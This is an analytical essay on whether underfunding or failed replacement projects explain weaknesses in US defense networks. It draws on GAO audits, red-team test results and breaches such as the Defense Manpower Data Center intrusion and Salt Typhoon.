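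No public record connects a specific cut to a specific weakness, such as an unsupported server that an office planned to replace before it lost the money. The cuts may have been harmless, but there are other possible explanations. Details of some cyber programs are classified, and small shifts of money within a single O&M account rarely appear in public documents. The department's leaders may not be able to see all of the spending themselves. Davies, the chief information officer, told senators in March that she had found cloud contracts "everywhere" and that the existing arrangement wasn't the best way to "see the spend". The Pentagon has never passed a financial audit and hopes to do so by the end of 2028.

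Senators also have trouble tracing the money. At the same hearing, Senator Rosen asked for warning of any "significant budget swings" because the 2027 request was already nearly two months late and would leave little time for scrutiny. She complained of a "trust deficit" between the department and the committee. The lack of a paper trail is therefore only weak evidence against Rounds's claim, but the claim still rests largely on his word.

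The cuts seem to have been uneven. Stanton thanked Congress in March for its "great support" of a program to strengthen the shared backbone. If that program has been well funded while individual offices' servers have not, a single figure for "the network" would not show the difference.

### Did weapons come first?

The Post's explanation differs from Rounds's, since a new bomber is far from a "near-term priority." If weapons programs took the networks' money, budget records should show money moving from O&M into procurement and research over the years. If Rounds is right, much of it would have moved within O&M, toward whatever was urgent that year. The border mission and the Iran war fit his account better, but two recent cases are weak evidence about three decades.

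The Department of War contradicts the Post, saying that defense spending has for many years "prioritized maintenance of aging equipment" over buying and developing the next generation. The 2027 request is meant to reverse this by putting more than half of the money into procurement and research. The department had an obvious reason to describe the past this way, since it was arguing for a budget full of new weapons.

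Even if it is right about the spending, upkeep could still have suffered, because old equipment gets more expensive to maintain. In April 2026 GAO reported that the department had identified critical growth in operating and support costs in 14 of the 36 weapon systems it reviewed for fiscal 2023 and 2024. "Critical" means that the cost estimate rose by at least 25 percent. A service facing such growth can spend more on maintenance every year and still fall behind.

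The department has often maintained its weapons poorly too, so a preference for weapons probably doesn't explain why networks lost money. *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that GAO had made 46 recommendations on maintaining the F-35 fighter since 2014 and that the Pentagon had carried out 14 by March 2026. The program office needs another $13.7 billion through fiscal 2031, mostly for spare parts and repair capacity, according to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025*. Part of that sum would cover shortfalls in the maintenance money the services had planned.

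The 2027 request would fund 85 new F-35s, up from 47 the year before. Spending on buying and developing the jet would rise from $13.2 billion to $21.4 billion. That one-year increase of $8.2 billion is about 60 percent of what the program office says it needs over several years to maintain the jets properly.

The F-35 isn't an isolated case. The share of vehicles fit for their missions has fallen since fiscal 2015 for 16 of 18 types of Army and Marine Corps ground vehicle, GAO found, according to Shephard Media's *GAO highlights the need for more commercial data and availability improvements*. GAO's April report covers the Army's remotely operated weapons station, a gun mount that a soldier can fire from inside a vehicle. The station needs software updates, which have apparently been delayed even though GAO estimated that updating every unit could save more than $130 million and keep the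 stations working effectively for another 30 years.

Buildings follow a similar pattern. The department aims to fund 90 percent of its facilities' maintenance needs, but the services have been funding about 80 percent, and the backlog reached an estimated $285 billion in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Better Information on Risks and Challenges Needed to Improve Oversight* (2026). GAO's *Defense Infrastructure* (2022) put the fiscal 2020 backlog at $137 billion or more. The two estimates may not cover the same buildings, so the backlog may not have doubled. Over a recent five-year period, the department spent an average of $14.6 billion a year on new facilities, as Rogelberg noted.

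The combined infrastructure budget for 2026 was the highest in at least 20 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Infrastructure Funding in the 119th Congress* (2026). But even a record budget doesn't quickly clear a huge backlog that has built up over years of underfunding. The rise in cyber spending could likewise be slow to clear deferred network upgrades.

All this suggests that the department prefers buying new things to maintaining old ones, whether or not they are weapons, and the preference seems to include computers. The 2027 request includes $46 billion, over several years, for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers and data centers, more than twice that year's request for all cyber activities. The money would come from the extra $350 billion. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* has eight headings, none of them for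 networks, although some network spending could be inside the $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". Congress may share the preference. Senate appropriators' list of areas that deserved more money in 2027 included munitions, drones, missile defense, ships and several others, but not networks.

The comparison with the F-35 is imperfect because the jet's condition also results from parts shortages and a constrained supplier base. A general preference for new purchases also doesn't prove that any particular dollar went from a server to a fighter. But that preference does make the Post's explanation look too narrow, since moving money out of weapons programs wouldn't help the old servers if the department spent it on new data centers.

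Barracks may be the most encouraging precedent. After years of complaints about mold and broken fire systems, the department has requested $21.5 billion in 2027 to eliminate its poor and failing barracks, more than it requested for cyber. It could estimate the cost because inspectors had rated the buildings. Nobody has published a comparable list of overdue network equipment, so Congress has no obvious way to estimate the cost of a similar effort.

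## Audits: which systems are old and why replacements failed

The modernization of the department's business systems, such as its pay and health care software, has been on GAO's High-Risk List of government programs in need of transformation since 1995, according to GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025). The listing is probably the longest public record of trouble with the department's computers, and it coincides with the three decades that General Stanton spoke of at Billington.

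The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because an audit of payroll software can't establish whether the routers on Stanton's networks are out of date. The department is also on the list partly because it kept missing its commitments on cost, schedule and performance, which it could do only on projects it had started and at least partly paid for. The department may therefore have paid for many of its upgrades, only for them to fail, an explanation that differs from both Senator Rounds's and the Post's.

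The department has been slow to get off the list. In April 2023, GAO reported that work on a plan to fix the problems had been stalled since 2021. The department described a new approach that September, but by January 2025 it still had not carried out 21 of GAO's recommendations on business systems.

GAO listed the department's financial management as high-risk in the same year, 1995, partly because of weak financial systems. In November 2026 the department failed its financial audit for the ninth year in a row, though an official said that a majority of its units had passed for the first time (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organizing finances*). The department's attempt to replace its travel system shows that a failed financial audit has some bearing on old software, even though it isn't a finding about security.

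### What the yearly review covers

Congress requires GAO to review the department's IT programs every year through March 2029. The sixth review, published in June 2025, covered the 24 business programs that the department had listed as major on the Federal IT Dashboard, a public website on government technology spending. A business system generally qualifies as major if its budget exceeds $250 million over five years. GAO analyzed the spending data, collected program documents and sent all 24 program offices a questionnaire in September 2024.

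The department planned to spend $10.9 billion on these programs from fiscal 2023 through 2025. For 2025, it requested about $4.2 billion for them, less than 9 percent of its $47.8 billion request for unclassified IT. The review does not cover networks, classified systems or the software inside weapons. The Post probably took its figures from this review. If so, its article about networks used figures for payroll, health and supply software.

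Program officials said the 24 systems were 16 years old on average. The 2024 edition covered 21 programs and gave an average of 17 years, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The drop must come from changes in the list, since the same systems would have been a year older. GAO calculated each age by subtracting the program's starting date from the current year, which can mislead. A program that began in 2009 may run on servers bought last year. Five of the 24 systems weren't in operation yet, so the average presumably includes years of development.

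The department's own definition of a legacy business system covers only systems it plans to retire within 36 months. Navy Enterprise Resource Planning (Navy ERP) and the Distribution Standard System qualify, but a much older system that the department plans to keep would not. An official could therefore reduce the number of legacy systems by canceling plans to replace them.

Navy ERP also seems to be working well, at least by its own measures. Officials reported that it met nine performance targets and missed none. The General Fund Enterprise Business System, which GAO didn't name as a legacy system, missed all five of its targets. Across the 19 programs with targets, officials reported meeting 72 of 110.

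The review also breaks down planned spending for these 24 programs, which the department's IT totals do not do. About 69 percent, or $7.5 billion, was for operating and sustaining systems. The other $3.4 billion, more than $1 billion a year, was for developing and modernizing them.

GAO found that two of the 24 programs lacked an approved cybersecurity strategy, which department rules require, and four had no plan to implement zero trust by the department's 2027 deadline. The first figure may be an improvement, since Defense One's *Several Pentagon IT programs still lack a cyber strategy, watchdog finds* (2024) described the same gap in "several" programs a year earlier. Both figures rely on the program offices' own answers and cover only planning documents, so a program with an approved strategy could still have a badly configured server. All but one of the programs reported doing some security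 testing, which is more reassuring, though testing helps only if someone fixes the flaws it finds.

### The 2026 edition

GAO publicized its 2026 review on September 29, too late for the Post's article. This time there were 18 business systems, with planned costs of $10.3 billion, according to GAO's *Fraud Risks in Defense IT Systems Are Costing Taxpayers Billions*. (The post's chart gives the period as fiscal 2024 through 2026, while its text refers to the last two fiscal years. The chart is more likely to be right, since the 2025 review also used a three-year period.)

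The new review concentrates on fraud. The department hadn't assessed the risk of fraud in five of the 18 systems and didn't know whether it had done so for another three. The staff managing 11 of the systems had received no training in the previous two years on how to detect fraud. Fraud can affect security as well as accounting. One contractor paid $8.4 million to resolve allegations that it had failed to provide required cybersecurity protections. If a contractor leaves out those protections, the department pays for security it doesn't get, and a budget total wouldn't show the problem.

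Navy ERP's planned cost rose from $1.62 billion in the 2025 review to $1.98 billion in the new one, which covers a period starting a year later. The system is due for retirement, but the Navy includes the cost of a modernized version, Navy ERP+, in the same line. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the increase is for upkeep and how much is for the replacement.

Later reviews may have less data because the White House budget office has taken steps to shut down the Federal IT Dashboard, which supplied the list of programs and their spending figures. In August 2026, GAO was still asking what agencies would have to report instead.

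### Sixty years old and still supported

For a second study, *Information Technology* (2025), GAO asked each of 24 federal agencies to name the three legacy systems it most needed to modernize. The agencies named 69 in total. GAO scored each system on 16 attributes, including age, vendor support, programming language, security risk and operating cost, and selected the 11 with the highest scores.

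One of the 11 systems belonged to the Defense Department. It was 60 years old, the oldest of the group, and used an outdated programming language. GAO withheld its name. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director who worked on the study, explained in a podcast that the auditors did not want to "create a target list" (GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025)).

The 60-year-old system's hardware and software still had support, but those of a 30-year-old system at the Department of Homeland Security did not, so the younger system might well be the easier target. Programs often stay in use after the machines they first ran on are replaced, so a system can contain code from the 1960s and still run on equipment that its maker patches. At the Environmental Protection Agency, a 51-year-old system had obsolete hardware with known flaws that nobody could fix without modernizing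 the system.

The lack of a plan is more worrying than the system's age. In 2019, GAO identified the department's system as needing modernization. Six years later, the department had no documented plan for it, although work was reportedly under way. Walsh said that very early projects might still be setting their milestones, but he confirmed that some agencies were modernizing without the basic plans he would hope to see.

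The study can't show how many such systems the department has. Each agency could name only three, whether it ran a few dozen systems or thousands, and the department chose its own candidates. GAO said that more systems across the government probably needed attention.

By February 2025, agencies had finished replacing or modernizing three of the ten critical systems on a similar GAO list from 2019. One of the three was a Defense Department system, according to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 'critical' legacy IT systems* (2025). The auditors also withheld that system's name, so other offices can't easily learn from how the department managed it.

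The best-known figure from this work is that federal agencies typically spend about 80 percent of their IT money on operating and maintaining existing systems. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT and cybersecurity. The 80 percent includes the running costs of new systems as well as old ones, even those completed as recently as last year, and it covers all agencies rather than the Defense Department alone.

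The figure also complicates the complaint that upkeep gets too little money, since upkeep already gets most of the money. Walsh's account of old systems suggests how both could be true. He said they cost more to maintain because the people who understood them have retired and, in some cases, the maker has gone out of business and nobody can buy spare parts. An office can then spend nearly its whole budget keeping an old system running and have little left for a new one.

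### Floppy disks, and whether old systems are safer

Walsh also recalled an earlier GAO study that found the department using floppy disks in a tertiary backup for its nuclear systems. The nuclear command system involved was the Air Force's Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which dated from the 1970s and was still in use in 2016, according to GAO. The case shows how long the department will tolerate very old equipment. If Walsh is right that the disks were in a tertiary backup, it is weaker evidence that anything important depended on them.

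The podcast's host asked Walsh whether old systems might be harder to hack than new ones. Walsh answered "yes and no". Few criminals would bother to learn a 1980s technology that hardly anyone uses. But China, Russia, Iran or North Korea would make the effort for a valuable enough target, and nobody is writing patches for the flaws they find.

Obscurity protects an old system only while the system is hard to learn about. AI may be making that easier, because an attacker with a model that can already read an old programming language needs much less training. Isolation from other machines is a stronger protection, but it ends as soon as someone connects the system to the network for convenience.

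The host then suggested that one modern system might be easier to hack than several old ones. Walsh replied that the hard part is getting inside the network, after which an intruder can move easily from one system to the next. That ease of movement is the best reason to consider payroll and travel software in a debate about military networks. Eight of the 11 systems in the study could not use zero trust, which is meant to stop such movement.

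### How the travel system outlived its replacement

GAO's *DOD Systems Modernization* (2026) gives the fullest account of a failed replacement. It covers an attempt of about eight years to replace the software that the department's employees use to arrange official trips.

The department introduced the Defense Travel System in the mid-1990s. Over the following decades, it displayed flight information improperly, let people book premium-class travel without authorization, and processed improper payments. In April 2015, the US Digital Service, a government technology team, recommended using ready-made commercial software.

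The department tested a commercial product from November 2015 to October 2017. It told Congress that the trial had been delayed and its scope had changed, partly because of turnover among the executives overseeing it. In 2018 the department awarded a contract for a prototype that used a simplified version of its travel rules. The prototype became MyTravel, and in October 2022 the department ordered some organizations to use it for every function it supported.

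That order left out the Army, Navy and Air Force, whose people do most of the traveling, because MyTravel didn't yet connect to their financial systems. Seven months later, an under secretary declined to extend the contract and sent everyone back to the Defense Travel System.

GAO identified four causes: nobody had enough authority to lead the change, the program was poorly managed, the department did too little to find out what the services needed, and it didn't properly include users in setting the requirements. GAO drew heavily on the department's own "lessons learned" document. According to that document, the department didn't get the Army's views on key features until MyTravel was already operating. It also never set a firm date for turning off the old system, so units that disliked MyTravel could put off switching.

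Many units had good reason to delay switching to MyTravel. It lacked some features of the old system, such as support for long temporary assignments, and new features were slow to arrive. Some organizations also had to correct MyTravel's financial transactions by hand because their accounting software couldn't make the adjustments automatically, and these corrections made it harder for the services to pass their financial audits.

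These problems were hard to fix because the department had chosen commercial software. The product was difficult to customize, and the department had bought it under a fixed-price contract that left little room for changes. Federal law also requires the department to minimize the tailoring of commercial products. The alternative was to change the department's travel rules to suit the software, but no official involved had enough authority to do that.

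Better programmers or more of them would probably not have saved MyTravel, since most of the disputes were about who had to change. For the same reason, AI tools that write code may do less for modernization than one might hope. (Only two of the 24 programs in the June 2025 review reported using generative AI in software development, a figure that is surely out of date.)

After a working group and a business case, the department decided to put more money into the Defense Travel System instead of trying again to replace it. The improvements are due to start in fiscal 2027 and take six years, and the system will be nearly 40 years old when they end. GAO compared the plan with 22 practices and legal requirements connected to the earlier failure. The department had fully addressed 12, partly addressed six and not addressed four. It still hadn't fully documented the main milestones.

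The department has a reasonable case for this choice. Employees know the system, it already connects to the payment systems, and officials can pay for improvements from existing budgets without starting a new program. They have also kept updating it for changes in travel rules, financial reporting and cybersecurity standards, so a system can be 30 years old and still have been upgraded regularly.

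### Programs that grew, and one that lost money

The problems extended beyond travel. In the June 2025 review, officials from 14 of the 24 programs reported changes to cost or schedule since January 2023. Costs rose in 12 programs, by between $6.1 million and $815.5 million, with a median increase of $173.5 million. Seven programs were late by between three months and four years, with a median delay of 15 months. Only one was ahead of schedule, by two months. The share of programs reporting changes was higher in the previous year's review, at 15 of 21, according to The Stack.

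Officials from four of the programs expected to "rebaseline", or replace the programs' official cost and schedule targets. They gave GAO very different reasons.

| Program | Planned spending, fiscal 2023–2025 | Change in cost or funding | Delay | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Integrated Personnel and Pay System | $180 million | Up $682 million | 12 months | Redesigns that stakeholders requested, work on data accuracy, extra stages to reduce technical risk |
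| Defense Agencies Initiative | $358 million | Up $333 million | 48 months | More organizations adopting the system, more program support |
| Maintenance Repair and Overhaul | $269 million | Up $815.5 million | 15 months | Customization, new requirements, work to reduce schedule risk |
| Naval Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul | $388 million | Down $340 million | 3 months | Navy moved funds elsewhere; unstable software and a change of installation site |

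The Defense Agencies Initiative's four-year delay may be the least troubling, though it looks the worst, because the program was taking on new customers, including US Cyber Command, which adopted it in 2024. GAO noted that extra work can raise a program's costs without any mismanagement.

The pay system and the Maintenance Repair and Overhaul program look more like MyTravel, because people kept asking for changes to unfinished software. Each program's cost increase was at least three times what the department planned to spend on it over three fiscal years.

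These two programs also released software unusually slowly. Of the 11 programs that were writing new features, nine delivered them at least every six months, as the White House budget office asks. Maintenance Repair and Overhaul took seven to nine months between releases, and the pay program was still working out a timetable for its payroll features. Frequent releases let users catch a mistake before programmers build much on top of it. But the slow releases could also be a result of the programs' problems, since a program in trouble has less to release.

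Programs more generally seem to be weak at listening to users. Officials from 21 of the 24 programs said they surveyed users about their experience, but only four programs had formal agreements with their users. Three of the 11 programs writing software didn't show that they used the required tools and measures for tracking customer satisfaction and progress.

Of the programs audited, the naval program comes closest to Rounds's account of IT as the "bill payer". The Navy moved part of the program's funding to other priorities, and the program lost $340 million. The fit is imperfect because officials attributed the three-month delay to unstable software and a change of site, not to the cut, and because the cut affected a new system that was still in development. GAO didn't report what the Navy bought with the money.

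Large replacements can also succeed. The most expensive of the 24 programs, at $1.96 billion over three years, was the modernization of the department's health care management system. The program had approval to deploy to all its planned users and reported missing none of its performance targets.

### Too little money, or money that didn't work?

Taken at face value, the June 2025 review is stronger evidence of failed upgrades than of a lack of money. Costs rose for twelve programs and fell for only two, and officials attributed just one of those decreases to a budget cut. Major business programs that got into trouble usually ended up costing more. MyTravel went through a pilot, a prototype and a full contract before it failed.

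But the review includes only programs with large budgets, so it would not list an upgrade that an office asked for and never got. The 24 programs therefore can't show how often upgrades go unfunded.

The July 2025 study avoids this problem because agencies named their worst systems whether or not they had money to replace them. Two of the 11 systems had no modernization plan, including the department's 60-year-old system. That doesn't prove the agencies lacked money, though. Walsh said on the podcast that modernization takes so long because these systems are large and critical, and because agencies often have less funding than they would like and often lack expertise.

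The auditors' methods may also bias their findings. GAO grades programs against lists of good management practices, so it can readily notice weak leadership or a missing milestone. It's harder to show that a well-run program would have succeeded with another $50 million. The department's document on MyTravel mentions "an unexpected lack of resources", but GAO's four main causes don't include a shortage of money.

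The two causes also reinforce each other. When a replacement fails, the department has paid for the new system and must keep paying for the old one. An increase of $815.5 million in one program may take money from another office's upgrade. Officials in the June 2025 review, in turn, named budget constraints among their main challenges, along with changing requirements and turnover of leaders and staff. A program that loses money halfway through may have to cut the features that would have persuaded people to switch.

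Rounds could be right that the department raided its IT budgets, but restoring the money still might not clear the backlog. Extra funds in 2022 would not have given anyone the authority to rewrite the travel rules, though they might well have helped an office replace an old server with an ordinary commercial one.

The failures in the audits mostly involve software that has to reproduce the department's own rules about pay, travel or repairs. Replacing the routers, switches and standard servers in Stanton's networks doesn't require agreement on such rules, so a lack of money or attention is a more plausible reason for delay than a failed project, though the audits don't test this.

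Moving many organizations onto one shared network, as the department is now trying to do with DoDNet, is different. Like MyTravel, it involves many owners who have their own ways of working and some reason to wait. Walsh advised planning from the start how to shut down whatever is being replaced, so that nobody has to maintain both. If the department keeps an old network running beside its replacement, it will have to patch both.

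## Test attacks and real intrusions on defense networks

An audit can establish a system's age, but age is an unreliable guide to how hard the system is to break into. Attacking it is a more direct test. DISA began test attacks on the Defense Department's own computers in 1992, and GAO's *Information Security* (May 1996) gives the results of the first few years. The report came out about 30 years before General Stanton's speech, so its results describe the networks at the start of the period he complained about.

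### DISA's 38,000 attacks

The department then had more than 2.1 million computers and 10,000 local networks, and it was linking thousands of the machines to the internet. DISA's staff made 38,000 test attacks on computers at military sites over the internet, as a hacker would, and got in 65 percent of the time.

The organizations that owned the computers detected 988 of the roughly 24,700 successful attacks, or 4 percent, and reported only 267 to DISA. The low detection rate is arguably worse than the attacks' success rate, because a defender who detects an intruder can still remove him and fix the vulnerability.

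GAO concluded that about 1 in 150 successful attacks drew an active response, but its own figures give about 1 in 93. The lower rate is roughly right for all 38,000 attacks, including those that failed. This error makes little difference. The report also cites a less reliable number, DISA's estimate that the department might have suffered as many as 250,000 attacks in 1995. Military installations reported 559 that year. If they reported real attacks at the same rate as DISA's test attacks, the true number would be about 80,000.

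The causes were mainly poor security practices rather than worn-out equipment. In one common attack, the intruder hid code in an email. The mail program ran the code while looking for the address, and because that program had full control of the machine, the intruder could give himself a password. Other intruders guessed weak passwords or used known flaws that nobody had fixed. According to GAO, most system administrators lacked security training and the time to do the job properly. Many of the department's rules dated from when its computers were isolated from one another, and none set standards for correcting vulnerabilities.

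The department's networks were already easy to break into in 1996, and GAO's follow-up, *DOD Information Security*, reported that serious weaknesses had continued. This record fits Stanton's complaint about three decades of deferral, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the department connected its computers before it knew how to protect them and never caught up.

The 1996 report also contains an early version of the argument now made about AI. It reproduces a Defense Department chart showing that attackers need less knowledge as their tools improve. It also mentions SATAN, a program for finding security weaknesses that was so easy to use that a near-beginner could launch automated attacks with it. Nicholas Leiserson told the Washington Post much the same about AI in 2026. He may well be right, but each generation of tools has reduced the skill attackers need, so the important question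 is how much further AI reduces it.

### A surprise exercise and a review of weapons

In 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff held an exercise called Eligible Receiver without warning the people who ran the military's networks. A National Security Agency team played hostile hackers and used publicly available tools to break into military networks, including some that commanders relied on to direct operations. The exercise showed that a determined attacker could use the kinds of weaknesses DISA had been finding to threaten military operations, though it produced no success rate because it was a single campaign by skilled people. The department set up a joint task force to defend its networks the following year.

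Testers examined weapons under development from 2012 to 2017 and found that nearly all of them had vulnerabilities that could endanger the mission, according to GAO's 2018 review of weapon systems. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

Another case in that review is closer to what Stanton described. A program had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control of the system again. Officials said they had identified a solution and blamed a contractor's error for the failure to put it in place. A bigger budget apparently wouldn't have prevented this delay.

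### What the department's test office has found

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether military equipment works under realistic conditions. The office also arranges test attacks on networks in use, carried out by "red teams", groups from the armed services that play the enemy.

In fiscal 2017, the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) still found persistent flaws in software patching, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report*. A year later, red teams were finding it harder to break into networks, but the office estimated that the improvements were "not outpacing the growing capabilities of potential adversaries", as Edwards (2019) reported in *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*. That year's findings were based on 50 cybersecurity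 tests with combatant commands and the services, and nearly 70 other events, according to MeriTalk. In fiscal 2019, critical missions remained "at high risk of disruption", according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*.

Under the 2018 finding, a network could improve every year and still be in more danger, so an official who points to steady modernization and one who warns of growing danger could both be right. The finding also predates today's AI, so if attackers had a lead, it didn't begin with that technology.

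In some of this work, the testers repeated the same attack after the owners had made repairs. Such retests would be strong evidence about deferred maintenance, because they show directly whether anyone fixed a known flaw, but DOT&E warned that it was running short of teams to do them. DOT&E's later report *Cyber Assessment Program* described the red teams as "stretched thin by high demand".

This shortage makes it less reassuring when a network passes a test. A small team with a couple of weeks will miss weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service could find in a year. The result is more reliable when a network fails, because a better team could presumably also break in if an overworked one did.

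DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which has the office's most recent overall figures, assessed whether 12 systems could survive the threats they would face in combat. Six could, two partly could and four could not. The six that fell short did so mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack. In the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems (30 percent) had passed.

The rise from 30 to 50 percent is weak evidence of progress because the sample is only 12 systems. If each system still had a 30 percent chance of passing, six or more of the 12 would pass about one year in eight. The systems also differ from year to year, and "survivable" covers missiles and jamming as well as hacking. The 12 are a small part of the 173 systems on the office's oversight list.

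A bigger problem for measuring neglect is that these tests mostly cover new or upgraded equipment. A system can pass before it enters service and then miss ten years of patches. DOT&E recommended collecting cyber data during sustainment to see how survivability changes, which suggests the department doesn't already do this routinely.

The tests also have gaps. The office considered testing fully adequate for only 16 of the 26 systems whose testing it assessed that year. The limitations it listed included networks or subsystems that were "off-limits to cyber testing". These exclusions may be justified, since a test attack could interrupt real work, but the networks considered too risky to test are probably among the more fragile ones.

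Some of the evidence is secret or missing. The results of cyber tests on parts of the F-22A fighter are in a classified report. The public entry on the KC-46A tanker mentions two test attacks in December 2024 without giving the outcome. DOT&E said there was too little data to evaluate whether the systems US Cyber Command uses for its own operations would keep working under attack.

Zero trust ought to be the easiest part of the modernization to test with a red team. The team could start with one ordinary employee's stolen password and compare how far it gets on networks with and without the new protections. Little public evidence of this kind exists. *DOD's Annual Weapon Test Report Details Findings on Digital Modernization Efforts* (Edwards, 2024) reports that the test office has recommended attack tests for all of the department's large IT modernization programs. *Zero Trust Sprint Update*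 (Resnick, 2025) sets out the department's plan to have zero trust on all its unclassified and secret networks before the end of fiscal 2027. Resnick runs the program, and the plan describes goals rather than test results.

### Why the results don't form a trend

DISA got in 65 percent of the time in the early 1990s, and half of the systems fell short in fiscal 2025. The first figure is a share of attempts and the second is a share of systems, so comparing them doesn't show whether defenses have improved.

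| Tests | Targets | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|
| DISA, from 1992 | Computers at military sites, attacked over the internet | 65 percent of single attacks got in |
| Eligible Receiver, 1997 | Military networks in use | One campaign, with no rate |
| GAO's 2018 review | Weapons under development | Nearly all had a vulnerability that endangered the mission |
| DOT&E, fiscal 2025 | Major systems, mostly new or upgraded | 6 of 12 survivable against the threats considered |

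The number of tries alone can greatly change the result of a test. If each attack on a system has a 10 percent chance of working, independent of the others, a team that tries once has a 10 percent chance of getting in. A team that tries ten times has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting in at least once. The defenses are equally good in both cases, but a report on the second team would make them look about six times worse.

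A red team's success rate also depends on where it starts. DISA attacked from the internet, while other red teams may begin with an account inside the network, on the reasonable assumption that a capable enemy will get one. Red teams also learn new methods over time, so a constant success rate could mean that the defenses improved just as fast.

Measuring a real trend would require similar attacks, by teams of similar skill, on a random sample of systems every year. Results also depend heavily on which organization is tested. In the 1990s, the Air Force ran tests like DISA's on its own systems and detected more of the attacks, which defense officials attributed to its larger and more experienced emergency response team.

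### Real intruders, and which ones become public

Real intruders choose their own targets and don't have to stop when a test ends, so their successes are better evidence of actual danger than successful test attacks are. But outsiders learn only about the intrusions that someone detects and then discloses. If defenders in the 1990s noticed real attacks as rarely as they noticed DISA's test attacks, the known cases were a small fraction of the total, and careless intruders were probably overrepresented among them.

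Disclosure rules further skew the sample toward thefts of personal data. An agency that loses Social Security numbers usually has to write to the people affected, and one of them will show the letter to a reporter. The agency sends no such letters when an intruder copies a network diagram.

In March and April 1994, a British hacker and an accomplice, still unidentified when GAO reported on the case in 1996, made more than 150 intrusions into Rome Laboratory, an Air Force research center in New York. They installed programs that captured passwords from network traffic, then posed as a trusted user of the laboratory to get into systems at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, a NASA center and several contractors. The Air Force took at least three days to notice the intrusions.

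The intruders copied material from a project on air tasking orders, the messages that tell pilots what to attack, and cleaning up cost the government more than $500,000. An Air Force report said "We have only the intruders to thank" for the absence of lasting damage. GAO replied, in effect, that the Air Force didn't know whether there was any. The break-in involved stolen passwords and computers that accepted connections from each other too readily, and a newer server set up the same way would have been no safer.

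### The Manpower Data Center breach

The most serious recent case involved the Defense Manpower Data Center, which holds more than 60 million personnel records on troops, civilian employees, contractors, veterans and their families. It became public two weeks after Stanton's speech. Oliverio's *Military personnel data exposed in breach, agency warns* (September 24, 2026) describes a letter warning people that unauthorized users had opened files containing their personal information.

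A defense official confirmed the main facts four days later, according to ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026). A "small number of unauthorized users" had access between October 2025 and July 2026. The files covered 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died, and included Social Security numbers and job details. The official said that the center fixed the vulnerability as soon as it discovered it, and that there was no evidence so far that anyone had misused the data.

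Cluley reports in *Pentagon personnel database breach exposes personal data of millions* that the flaw was in a file-sharing system. The department said in its own letters that the server held unencrypted personal information, according to Richards (2026) in *Class action alleges Department of War failed to protect data*.

On October 20, an active-duty Marine, Tristyn Edwards, and a former Marine, Morgan Stampfli, filed a class action over the breach in federal court in Washington. They accuse the department of taking nearly nine months to discover the intrusion (Law360, *Marines Sue DOD Over Data Breach Affecting 3M People*) and of ignoring cybersecurity flaws beforehand (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon ignored cybersecurity flaws before data breach, Marines' lawsuit says*). They allege that its failure to protect the records was willful and intentional. This matters because they are suing under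 the Privacy Act, which usually doesn't allow damages for simple carelessness.

The plaintiffs' best argument is that the center skipped its log reviews. Richards reported that department policy requires a system's owner to check its logs for suspicious activity at least once a week, which means at least 38 or so checks in nearly nine months. The dates alone don't rule out that the center did the reviews and saw nothing wrong, which would be almost as worrying.

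The complaint also cites the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2026), which it says found the department's overall information security program ineffective for five years. The advisory concerns compliance with a federal information security law across the whole department, so it is weak evidence about one file server. It is dated July 16, 2026, reportedly the same day the center discovered the breach, which was too late to serve as a warning, though earlier findings of the same kind might have done so.

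The evidence of harm is weaker. Edwards found $317.91 in fraudulent charges on his debit card, and Stampfli says someone used his card details and address for a $271.19 order that went to a stranger in Illinois. But according to Richards's list, the exposed files contained no card numbers. A thief could have combined the files with card details from another source, or the fraud could have been unrelated to the breach.

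The official didn't give enough detail to show whether deferred maintenance caused the breach, such as the software's age or whether its maker had released a patch before July. If a patch had been available for months, this is the sort of failure Stanton described. But the flaw could also have been a zero-day or a wrong setting that exposed the files. The official's phrase "unauthorized users" could also refer to insiders.

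If the center did fix the flaw immediately, the repair didn't have to wait for a new system or another year's budget. The delay was in detection, which was also the weakest part of DISA's results in the 1990s. Encrypting the files might also have limited the damage, though adding encryption to an old system can be a substantial upgrade.

### The National Guard and the contractors

In an espionage case, Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to China, targeted several National Guard networks in 2024, and the effects lasted into 2025, according to MeriTalk's *tracking federal cybersecurity highlights from 2025*.

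A June 2025 Department of Homeland Security memo, made public that July, reported that in one of these intrusions the group had "extensively compromised" one state's Army National Guard network between March and December 2024. The group had collected administrators' credentials, network diagrams, and data traffic between that network and its counterparts in every other state. The National Guard Bureau confirmed a compromise but said it had not disrupted the Guard's missions.

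The memo warned that the stolen material could help the group break into other states' networks, but it did not establish that the group had done so. The theft still shows how one organization's poor upkeep can endanger others, since an intruder with a working password can get into even a fully patched server.

It is less clear how Salt Typhoon first got into the Guard network. The memo listed vulnerabilities the group had exploited in other attacks, including a 2018 flaw in networking equipment, but it did not establish that the group had used any of them here. The breach would be a strong example for Stanton if the Guard unit had left the 2018 flaw open for six years and the group had entered through it.

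Even if an old flaw let the intruders in, patching it afterward would not have been enough, because they would still have had the credentials. MeriTalk describes a similar problem with BRICKSTORM, malware that let intruders stay inside government and private networks for long periods. They used stolen credentials for service accounts, which programs use to log in. Replacing passwords and watching for odd behavior would do more against this than buying new servers.

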